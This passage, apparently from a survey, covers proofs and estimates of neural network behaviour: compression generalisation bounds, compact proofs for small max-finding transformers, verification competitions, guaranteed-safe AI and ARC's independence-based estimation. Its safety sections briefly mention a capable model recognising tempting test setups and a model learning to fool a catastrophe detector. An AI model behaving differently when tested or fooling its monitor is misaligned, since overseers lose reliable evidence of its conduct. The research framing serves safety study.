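| GPT-2 Small, trained to be compressible | Documents | 96.41% | 12.12 |
| GPT-2 Small, rounded after training | Tokens | 74.82% | 7.61 |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded to 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 47.50% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded to 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 58.26% | 6.39 |

Random guessing would give an error of about 99.99% and a loss of 15 to 16 bits.

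The largest model has a weaker guarantee than the 7-billion-parameter one because it takes more bits to describe. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term is about 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one. Subtracting these from the guarantees leaves measured errors of roughly 41% and 38%, so the larger model made fewer mistakes.

These token-level guarantees limit the average error if someone drew the next word again for each context in the sampled text. They don't cover other contexts, such as a conversation that starts differently. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average error is still informative, because many contexts allow a wide range of next words. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

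*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound whose main term grows in proportion to the description length per token rather than its square root, which makes the bound tighter when that length is small. For a model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the real gap between loss on training text and loss on new text is usually tiny when a model sees its data only about once.

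In tests on the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues' bound improved with model size, even though the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. Larger models had a steadier loss from token to token and lost less accuracy from rounding. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model had absorbed by adding up how far its loss on each token had exceeded the final loss. This estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. They concede that the argument doesn't explain the shape of the loss curve.

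Better compression has since tightened the guarantees. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses self-generated training data to describe models in fewer bits and reports a guaranteed gap of 0.26 nats per token for a model with 247 million parameters.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to models fine-tuned to solve problems in mathematics and programming. They fix the original model in advance, so they only have to describe the change that fine-tuning makes. They first train a strong model without limiting its size, then train a second one to imitate it through a change that consists of very few numbers. With 10,000 training problems and a change that takes 100 bits, the guaranteed accuracy would be about 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The model's random choice of words adds a second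 source of error, so they draw all the random numbers beforehand, which makes each answer a fixed function of the problem and those numbers.

Their guarantees came within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy and exceeded the original models' accuracy by 9–51%. The method assumes that the original model is independent of the training problems, which would be false if some of those problems had leaked into its earlier training data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies compression to models that grade other models' answers, and uses a sharper inequality than earlier work on language models did.

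A developer who only wants to certify a finished model can test it on new documents. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, with no extra term for the length of the model's description. With 10,000 new documents and 95% confidence, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. The compression bounds are more useful as explanations. A 29-kilobyte model can't have memorised 8 million documents, so if it predicts them well, it must have found patterns that they share.

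### How skills combine

Language models can often combine skills in ways that probably never occurred in their training text. With 1,000 basic skills, there are about 8 trillion sets of five, so even an enormous collection of text can't contain good examples of them all. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to derive this ability from scaling laws.

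They assume that each piece of text requires several skills drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's excess loss shows up as wrong answers to questions about the text. Suppose each piece requires five of 1,000 skills and the model fails on 5% of the pieces. Each skill is required by about 0.5% of the pieces, so the model could fail on every piece that requires a given skill for only about ten skills. It must have some success with all the others.

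The next step in the argument is to join random pieces of text in pairs. A model that fails on 5% of single pieces fails on at most 10% of pairs, and a pair requires twice as many skills. A model with half the error rate therefore handles pairs as well as the old model handled single pieces. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data reduce the excess loss by slightly more than half. Scaling up this much should therefore roughly double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence.

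The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Nobody has a list of the skills, the skills in real texts aren't chosen at random, and the scaling law is taken as given. The theorem also doesn't describe any mechanism inside the network. But it did lead to testable predictions. Arora, Goyal and others asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a random topic that displayed several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias. More capable models could combine more skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills, and the models became better at combining four and five. These results support the prediction, but they don't establish that the random-skills picture is correct, because a different theory could predict them too.

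### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

Some people cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to argue that nobody can ever prove a large model safe. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless every such function has the property or none does.

The proof starts with any program, which may run forever. One can write a second program that runs the first and, only if the first finishes, behaves in a way that has the property in question. A procedure that could always detect the property would therefore also determine whether the first program ever stops, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

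A transformer can't serve as the second program, because it computes each token in a fixed number of steps. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so one could in principle run it on all of them and check each result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, that would take about 10^4699 runs. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer proof might reduce.

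Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a model works as an agent that can write notes, read them back and continue without limit, because such a system can simulate any computer program. A limit on its time and memory makes the problem finite again. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Researchers can still prove a property of one system, and engineers can choose designs that make the proof easier.

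### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, the number of theorems about language models depended on how many people could prove them. AI systems are now strong enough to change this. Bangachev and colleagues, for example, used language models to complete some of their proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025.

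In djbinder's count of results on the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The count doesn't support the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. That would limit its use here, since a counterexample can refute a general claim about networks but can't establish one.

Some of the new proofs overturned what experts believed. Most mathematicians thought that multiplying two n-digit numbers must take about n log n steps. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October take very slightly fewer. In November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, takes about n√(log n) operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026)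 that this proof has been checked in Lean, a proof assistant. The theorem is about the number of operations in linear circuits, an idealised kind of computation, so a program based on the new method may not run faster on a real chip, which also spends time moving data.

A proof checker verifies that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definitions describe what they care about. In November 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked results by a Claude model on lattice problems, which underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The results included a faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems, and a panel of cryptographers had to work out whether it threatened the encryption standards in use. Their report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the algorithm does not break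 those standards.

Theorems about language models need the same kind of judgement. A machine-checked version of the injectivity theorem could be correct and still fail to account for rounding, because its definition of a transformer would use exact real numbers.

A checker such as Lean would also accept a theorem whose assumptions nothing can satisfy. For example, no arrangement of a million documents can return every set of 100 with a margin of 0.1, so any statement about all such arrangements is vacuously true. Lean would accept a proof that they all need at least 425 dimensions, or that they all need at least a billion.

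Such mistakes are easier to miss when authors don't understand their own proofs. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worry that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The explanation gives others a chance to find out whether the author has thought about what the theorem means, though it doesn't make the proof more correct.

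Researchers can also check some things without following the whole proof. They can construct an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the problem with sets of 100 documents. They can also put real numbers into the constants, or look for violations in trained models, as Nikolaou and colleagues did. To prove something about one deployed model, they would have to include its actual parameters and the rounding in its arithmetic in the theorem's statement.

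## Proving how well one trained model performs

The clearest proofs about individual trained networks concern small transformers that only find the largest of four whole numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues inspected these networks to work out how they do this, then used the explanation to prove how often they succeed.

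The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Each network is a transformer with one layer, a single attention operation, vectors of 32 entries and 8,320 parameters. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting values. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

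### How the networks find the largest number

The network's attention operation computes a score for each number in the list and weights the numbers in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. Gross and colleagues multiplied together the matrices that produce the scores and split the result into a sum of simple patterns. The largest pattern was about 620 times the size of the next. In it, a number's score hardly depends on which number comes last in the list, and it rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1.

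Attending to a number mostly raises that number's score as the answer, so the network copies what it attends to. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The last number also has a small effect on the answer through a direct path that bypasses attention, and the order of the list has a small effect too. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy was 99.93%, almost the same as before.

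The network therefore finds the maximum by attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. This resembles the earlier theorem in which attention weights proportional to e^(βx) find a maximum. For lists like these, that theorem requires β to exceed 5.9, but the trained networks have a β of only 1.24. They still succeed because they score each possible answer separately, and the right one only needs the highest score. In the theorem, the answer comes from rounding a weighted average.

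### Turning the explanation into a proof

The theorem is a lower bound on accuracy. Let C be a program that reads a network's parameters and outputs a number. Gross and colleagues prove by ordinary mathematics that for every network M of this type,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running C on one trained network then gives a guaranteed accuracy for that network. The complete proof is the general argument plus a record of every step in that run. The record is much longer than the argument, so proof length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

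A program that always outputs 0 satisfies the inequality for every network, but its bound is vacuous. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. An explanation of the network makes it possible to write a program that gives a non-vacuous bound in fewer operations.

The first saving uses little more than the network's structure. Take the list 50, 20, 7, 31. For any wrong answer w, let v_i be the lead over 50 that w would get if the network attended only to the i-th number, and let d be the lead that w gets from the direct path. If e_i is the exponential of the i-th number's attention score, the total lead of w over 50 is

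Σ e_i (v_i + d) / Σ e_i

The denominator is always positive, so w can win only if the numerator is positive. The numerator is a sum with one term for each number in the list. If we replace both 20 and 7 with whichever of them has the larger term, the sum can't fall. A network that answers 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31 correctly must therefore be right about 50, 20, 7, 31 too. This calculation ignores the order of the list, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

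The program now has to check only lists made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number. There are fewer than 64³ (262,144) such combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

To make the proof shorter still, the researchers had to use what they had learned about attention. The sub-cubic proof groups together all numbers that are at least some gap g below the largest, and assumes that each gets as much attention, and does as much harm, as any number in the group could.

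Typical figures from the trained networks show when this works. Attending to the largest number puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other, while attending to a smaller number can put a wrong answer about 43 points ahead. A number that is 1 below the largest gets 0.29 times as much weight, so it could contribute 0.29 × 43, or 12.5 points, to a wrong answer. The proof fails because this is more than 7. A number that is 3 below the largest gets only 0.025 times as much weight, so even three such numbers contribute at most 3.2 points. If the direct path is also weak enough, the program can count all the lists in the group as correct at once. About 12% of lists contain a number that is 1 or 2 below the largest, and the proof has trouble with these although the networks nearly always get them right.

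The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on the direct path | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million operations, or one for every eight lists it covers. The crudest version in the table guarantees about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, fewer than the number of lists made of one number repeated four times.

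The correction for averages deals with worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to the right answer's lead and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But the lowest value of the first part is 0 and that of the second is −10, so a proof that bounds the parts separately has to allow for a total of −10, which no input can produce. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the average of one part to the other before looking for the worst case. Without the correction, the guarantee for the same networks falls by half.

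A low bound can therefore come from a clumsy proof as well as from a bad network or a wrong explanation. But the quality of the explanation also affects the bound. One group of proofs replaces the attention scores with their main pattern and bounds the remainder. These proofs tended to give higher bounds for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant, because the pattern described those networks more accurately.

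### Why small errors ruin a bound

To check whether part of a network matters, experimenters often ablate it, meaning they remove it or overwrite it with an average value. If accuracy hardly changes, they conclude the part is unimportant. A proof can't rely on this, because the part might still cause errors on untested inputs. Gross and colleagues instead set every part they can't explain to the values that would hurt the network most, a method they call pessimal ablation.

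The worst case can be much worse than the typical one, because small errors with random signs mostly cancel, while errors with the same sign add up. A proof that relies on cancellation has to show that it happens, which usually requires either an explanation of why the errors cancel or the full calculation that the proof was supposed to avoid.

Gross and colleagues measured this effect in one of their networks. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left four that looked like noise. They multiplied these together and found that the noise could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

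Gross and colleagues wanted a proof that avoided multiplying the matrices out. They instead multiplied together the most each matrix can stretch a vector, which gave a bound of 43, equivalent to changing a number by about 6. A measure of each matrix's size that takes less compute gave 2,732, equivalent to changing a number by about 390, when the numbers only go up to 63. With that bound, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 0 than to 63. A better method reduced the bound to 5.7 but took more compute.

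They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors do not build up. If so, better interpretability research would not solve the problem. They suggest that researchers could instead assume the errors behave typically, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Longer lists and language models

The longer the list, the more computation a proof saves. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. Running a network on every list of 20 would take about 2^148 operations, which is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

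Brute force is even less practical for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Suppose a billion computers had each been running a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago. They would have completed about 4 × 10^35 runs, enough to cover every seven-token prompt but not every eight-token prompt.

The number of operations in the cubic proof grows only with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 20 would take about 10^17 operations, which a single AI chip could do in minutes. But the argument works only for a network with one layer of attention and no other nonlinear parts. Language models have dozens of layers, and nobody has an explanation of one that is nearly as complete as "attend to larger numbers and copy them" is for this small network.

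### Proofs for other small networks

Most layers in a language model also contain a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of units that apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies this block in transformers that add two numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had identified the block's inputs and outputs but treated the block itself as a black box.

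Yip and colleagues found that each unit in the MLP in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral, which is largest for the right answer. The error depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so a program can bound it by going through the units once, without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The bound guarantees only that the error is smaller than the integral. It covers the MLP and does not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

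Proofs can also help researchers decide between rival explanations, such as the two teams' conflicting accounts of how small networks combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects and tried to use one of these accounts to prove how accurate the networks were. The resulting proof could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. They then developed a fuller explanation that includes both teams' observations, and a proof based on it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. This proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

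For most of the other networks, the new proof guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues investigated these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the explanation described. An ordinary experiment might not have revealed this. When they repeated one team's interventions on a network they knew did not fit that team's account, the results still supported the account. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof by hand may do it badly.

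Writing a new proof for every network also takes a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of latents to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof bounds the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, layer by layer. If ε_l is the largest possible difference after layer l, then

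ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + new error in layer l

where K_l is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two vectors. If every layer can double a distance and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after 10 layers and about 10^13 after 50. In tests on small models that write children's stories, the bound was informative for a single MLP but vacuous for a whole model.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This makes the crosscoder easier to use in a proof, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a complete model.

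### Guarantees around a single input

Formal verification of neural networks is an older field, and its methods can handle much larger networks, but most of its guarantees are local. A typical guarantee is that a classifier will give a photograph the same label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a small amount ε. This covers infinitely many images, all of them close to one photograph. Proving it for 100 photographs guarantees nothing about the next one. The bounds for the networks that find a maximum are global because they cover every possible list.

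Most verifiers work by passing ranges through the network. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, multiplying it by −2 gives a result between −1.2 and −0.8, and a program can repeat this for each operation until it reaches the output. The ranges always contain the true values, but they become too wide because the method ignores that several numbers depend on the same input. Better methods track some of these dependencies.

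*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared the two approaches by using simple ranges for part of the calculation. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 for networks with four layers of 256 units, and by almost 800 for a network with six layers.

When the ranges are too wide to answer a question, a verifier can split the question into cases, for example according to whether a ReLU unit is on or off. With enough cases, this always gives a definite answer for a network of ReLU units. But the number of cases can double with every unit, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

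Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that eight teams entered and seven finished. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer, because a verifier that sometimes proves false things is worse than having no verifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range tracking with splitting into cases. Kaulen and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

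Some recent tests involve much larger networks. *Veriphi* (2026) reports local guarantees for a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans how to assign cargo to flights and storage racks for Airbus. For 4 of 10 sample problems, the verifier proved that the model's plan would still meet the requirements if the details of the problem changed by up to 5%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran a verifier on a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and the purpose was to measure memory use. Parameter count alone doesn't show how hard a network is to verify, because errors build up with depth.

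Nobody has yet verified a complete large language model in this way. Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask whether a sparse autoencoder, or a similar substitute for the layer, remains accurate for rephrased inputs. For each word, they take the vectors of its synonyms and all the vectors in between, then use a verifier to try to bound the largest difference between the substitute's output and the real layer's.

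Special training reduced the certified difference by about 90% for an autoencoder on GPT-2's sixth layer. But only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 after a rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. They also verified stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

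Their guarantees also have a gap between layers. The verifier can't track synonyms from the input through the whole model, so at each layer they start with a new region around the activations of some sample sentences. They prove what happens inside that region, but not that every rephrased sentence ends up there. To close the gap, they would have to show that every output from one layer's region falls within the next layer's region. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region is about five times too small.

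### Formal guarantees of safety

Some researchers want proofs about AI systems far more powerful than these. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that building provably safe systems is the only way to control AI more capable than people. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

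Critics object that the properties people care about most, such as being harmless, have no formal definition. The theorem C(M) ≤ accuracy of M depends on a rule for scoring answers. That rule takes one line when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one that correctly marks every chatbot answer as harmful or harmless, partly because the same information about poisons can help a doctor or a murderer. A second language model could do the marking, but the theorem would then be about that model's verdicts, and any harmful answer it mistakenly marked as safe would count as safe.

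The inputs pose a similar difficulty. A guarantee that a chatbot behaves well on 99.99% of prompts is of limited use against someone looking for the other 0.01%. The world model is hard to write too. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model in enough detail. Proving that a piece of advice does no harm, for example, would require predicting what its reader will do.

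Proponents reply that a useful specification doesn't have to define harm in general. Engineers can already state precise requirements for many narrow systems. For example, verifiers have checked networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, against requirements about distances, speeds and angles. A specification can also be deliberately strict and forbid some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. If the verifier can't prove an action is safe, a simpler backup system takes over. The world model can include probabilities and ranges where the facts are uncertain.

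They also point out that an AI system could write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof before anyone runs the program. The proof would be about the program instead of the network, so nobody would have to reason about billions of parameters or assume the worst about the parts they don't understand. This has become more realistic as AI systems have got better at writing proofs.

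This is a good answer for software and for machines whose dangerous states people can measure, but it leaves out most of what a chatbot does. It also relies on people to think of every harm the specification should exclude. A controller that kept a power grid's voltage within limits by cutting power to a hospital would satisfy a specification that covered only voltage.

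## Estimating behaviour from the parameters when proof is too costly

A researcher who can't prove how often a model fails can run it many times and count the failures. If n independent runs produce no failures, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In the earlier example, 10,000 lists without a mistake gave an upper limit of 0.03%. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million runs without a failure. A model that passed that test and answered a billion prompts a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day.

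The 3/n rule works for a network of any size and requires no understanding of it, but it covers only the distribution the researcher sampled. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain company, and none of the test prompts mention it, three million successes are no evidence about prompts that do mention it. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) give another reason to look beyond sampling, which is that a highly intelligent system may recognise situations that testers set up to tempt it and not fall for them.

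Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than ruling it out. If the failure rate is p, n runs produce about np failures, give or take √(np), so an estimate to within 10% needs about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means about 100 million runs. With fewer than 1/p runs, sampling has a larger mean squared error (about p/n) than guessing that the rate is zero (p²).

### Assuming that unexplained parts are unrelated

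A proof can cover every input, but it has to allow for the worst behaviour of every part that nobody can explain, so the bound it gives is often too loose to be useful. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, are working on a third approach. They try to estimate a network's average behaviour from its parameters, treating parts with no known relationship as unrelated. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named this assumption the presumption of independence in 2022.

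Suppose each of two conditions holds for 10% of inputs. Someone who knows nothing else can prove only that both hold for at most 10% of inputs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1%. If someone later finds a reason why the conditions tend to occur together, they raise the estimate. Unlike a proved bound, the estimate can turn out to be wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and decides whether it is catastrophic. Suppose researchers inspect the detector and find that it flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and that these conditions are independent for the inputs they care about. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three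 chances separately takes about 3 million.

A proof that didn't assume the three conditions were independent could only guarantee a chance of at most 10^−6, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The chance would actually be 10^−6 if the conditions always occurred together. The low estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that researchers haven't missed a connection between the conditions.

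ARC wants to use such estimates in training. One procedure would search for the kinds of input on which a catastrophe is most likely, and another would adjust the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both need a new estimate at every step, and sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, but treats that as a separate problem.

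### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers conjecture that deduction from the parameters never has to do worse than sampling, and call this the matching sampling principle. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single run. According to the conjecture, every network architecture M has an estimation algorithm G that can do as well. For every setting of the parameters θ there is also an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, that makes G meet three conditions for every ε:

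- G takes at most about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of a single run.
- G is mechanistic.

In this form, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network two inputs, a context c and the usual random input x. The algorithm has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the second condition becomes

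E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. A short explanation has no room to list the answers for every context.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center describes a mechanistic estimate as one that deduces a network's average output from its structure, without assuming that the inputs tried are representative. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs and an explanation of the network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 for each of the hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n, using the observed outputs for those hundred inputs and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest.

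That is a terrible estimate if the network always outputs 1. ARC's answer is that such a network must have a short explanation for always outputting 1, and the conjecture allows the algorithm to have that explanation. More generally, a pattern too strong to be a coincidence should have a cause that someone could identify. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 in 49% of cases, where a naive calculation gives 50%. Sampling would detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, and the explanation can describe the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations.

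This argument supports the conjecture but is far from proving it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

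An explanation must also be found to be useful, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm observes the training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking no longer than the training itself. This would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model. The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, whereas most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand.

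### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One of the smallest reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to report the position of the second-largest, which here is just the smaller one. It has two units, which start at zero and change after each number x according to

h ← ReLU(Ah + bx)

Here h is the pair of unit values, A is a 2 × 2 table of weights and b is a pair of weights. Four more weights turn the final values into a score for each position, and the network outputs the position with the higher score.

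An ideal version of this network, which ARC built by hand, makes the analysis easier to follow. Let b be (1, −1), so that after the first number the units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). Let A give each unit the other unit's old value minus its own. The first unit then receives ReLU(−x₀) − ReLU(x₀) + x₁, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second receives x₀ − x₁. Let the score for the first position be the first unit minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and let the score for the second position be the negative of that. The network is then always correct, because it picks the first position exactly when x₀ is smaller.

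The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly different. It contains no constant terms, so its answer depends only on the direction of the point (x₀, x₁) from the origin. The plane splits into six wedges, and in each one the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers we can calculate from the weights. In four of the wedges, this difference always has the right sign.

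The other two wedges contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁. The network would have to have a₀ = a₁ there to be right every time, but the trained values differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer therefore has a slope that is off by 1/2,048. Near the diagonal, this turns the line by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. Over both wedges, the network is wrong across a total angle of 1/2,048 out of the 2π radians in a full circle. If the inputs are independent and follow standard bell curves, every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is

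1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Measuring such a rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs, while this calculation takes a few arithmetic operations.

### Surprise accounting

ARC tests an estimate like this in two ways. It compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which is meant to determine whether the explanation is complete.

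An outcome with a chance of 1 in 2^k carries k bits of surprise. Each fact about the weights that the explanation uses adds some surprise. For example, a weight's sign would match the required pattern half the time by chance, so it adds one bit. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after the explanation. An empty explanation adds no surprise from the weights but leaves all the surprise about the accuracy.

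| Fact about the ten-parameter network | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculated error rate is nearly exact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Nobody has measured that number for this network, but ARC finds 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. The number can't exceed the space needed to store the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32 bits.

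The accounting penalises explanations that just check every case. The ten-parameter analysis did check each wedge, but there were only six. The number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps a network takes. In a much deeper network, a region-by-region check would carry far more surprise than the weights could account for.

### The network that ARC could not explain

The next network in the series has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network.

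The researchers did not manage this for a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 units do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, ignoring the latest one and treating negative numbers as zero. Others compare the latest number with the largest number in a list that leaves out one position. Leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, so these maximums help find the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that uses all ten maximums, one for each omitted position, and reaches 99% accuracy.

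But the hand-built network has 22 units and the trained network has 16, and the researchers have not managed to match most of the trained units to hand-built ones. Their descriptions of five trained units are approximate, and they had no way to calculate how the errors add up. Most of the other 11 trained units have many strong connections, which makes them harder to separate. The researchers understood quite a lot about the trained network but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of its accuracy.

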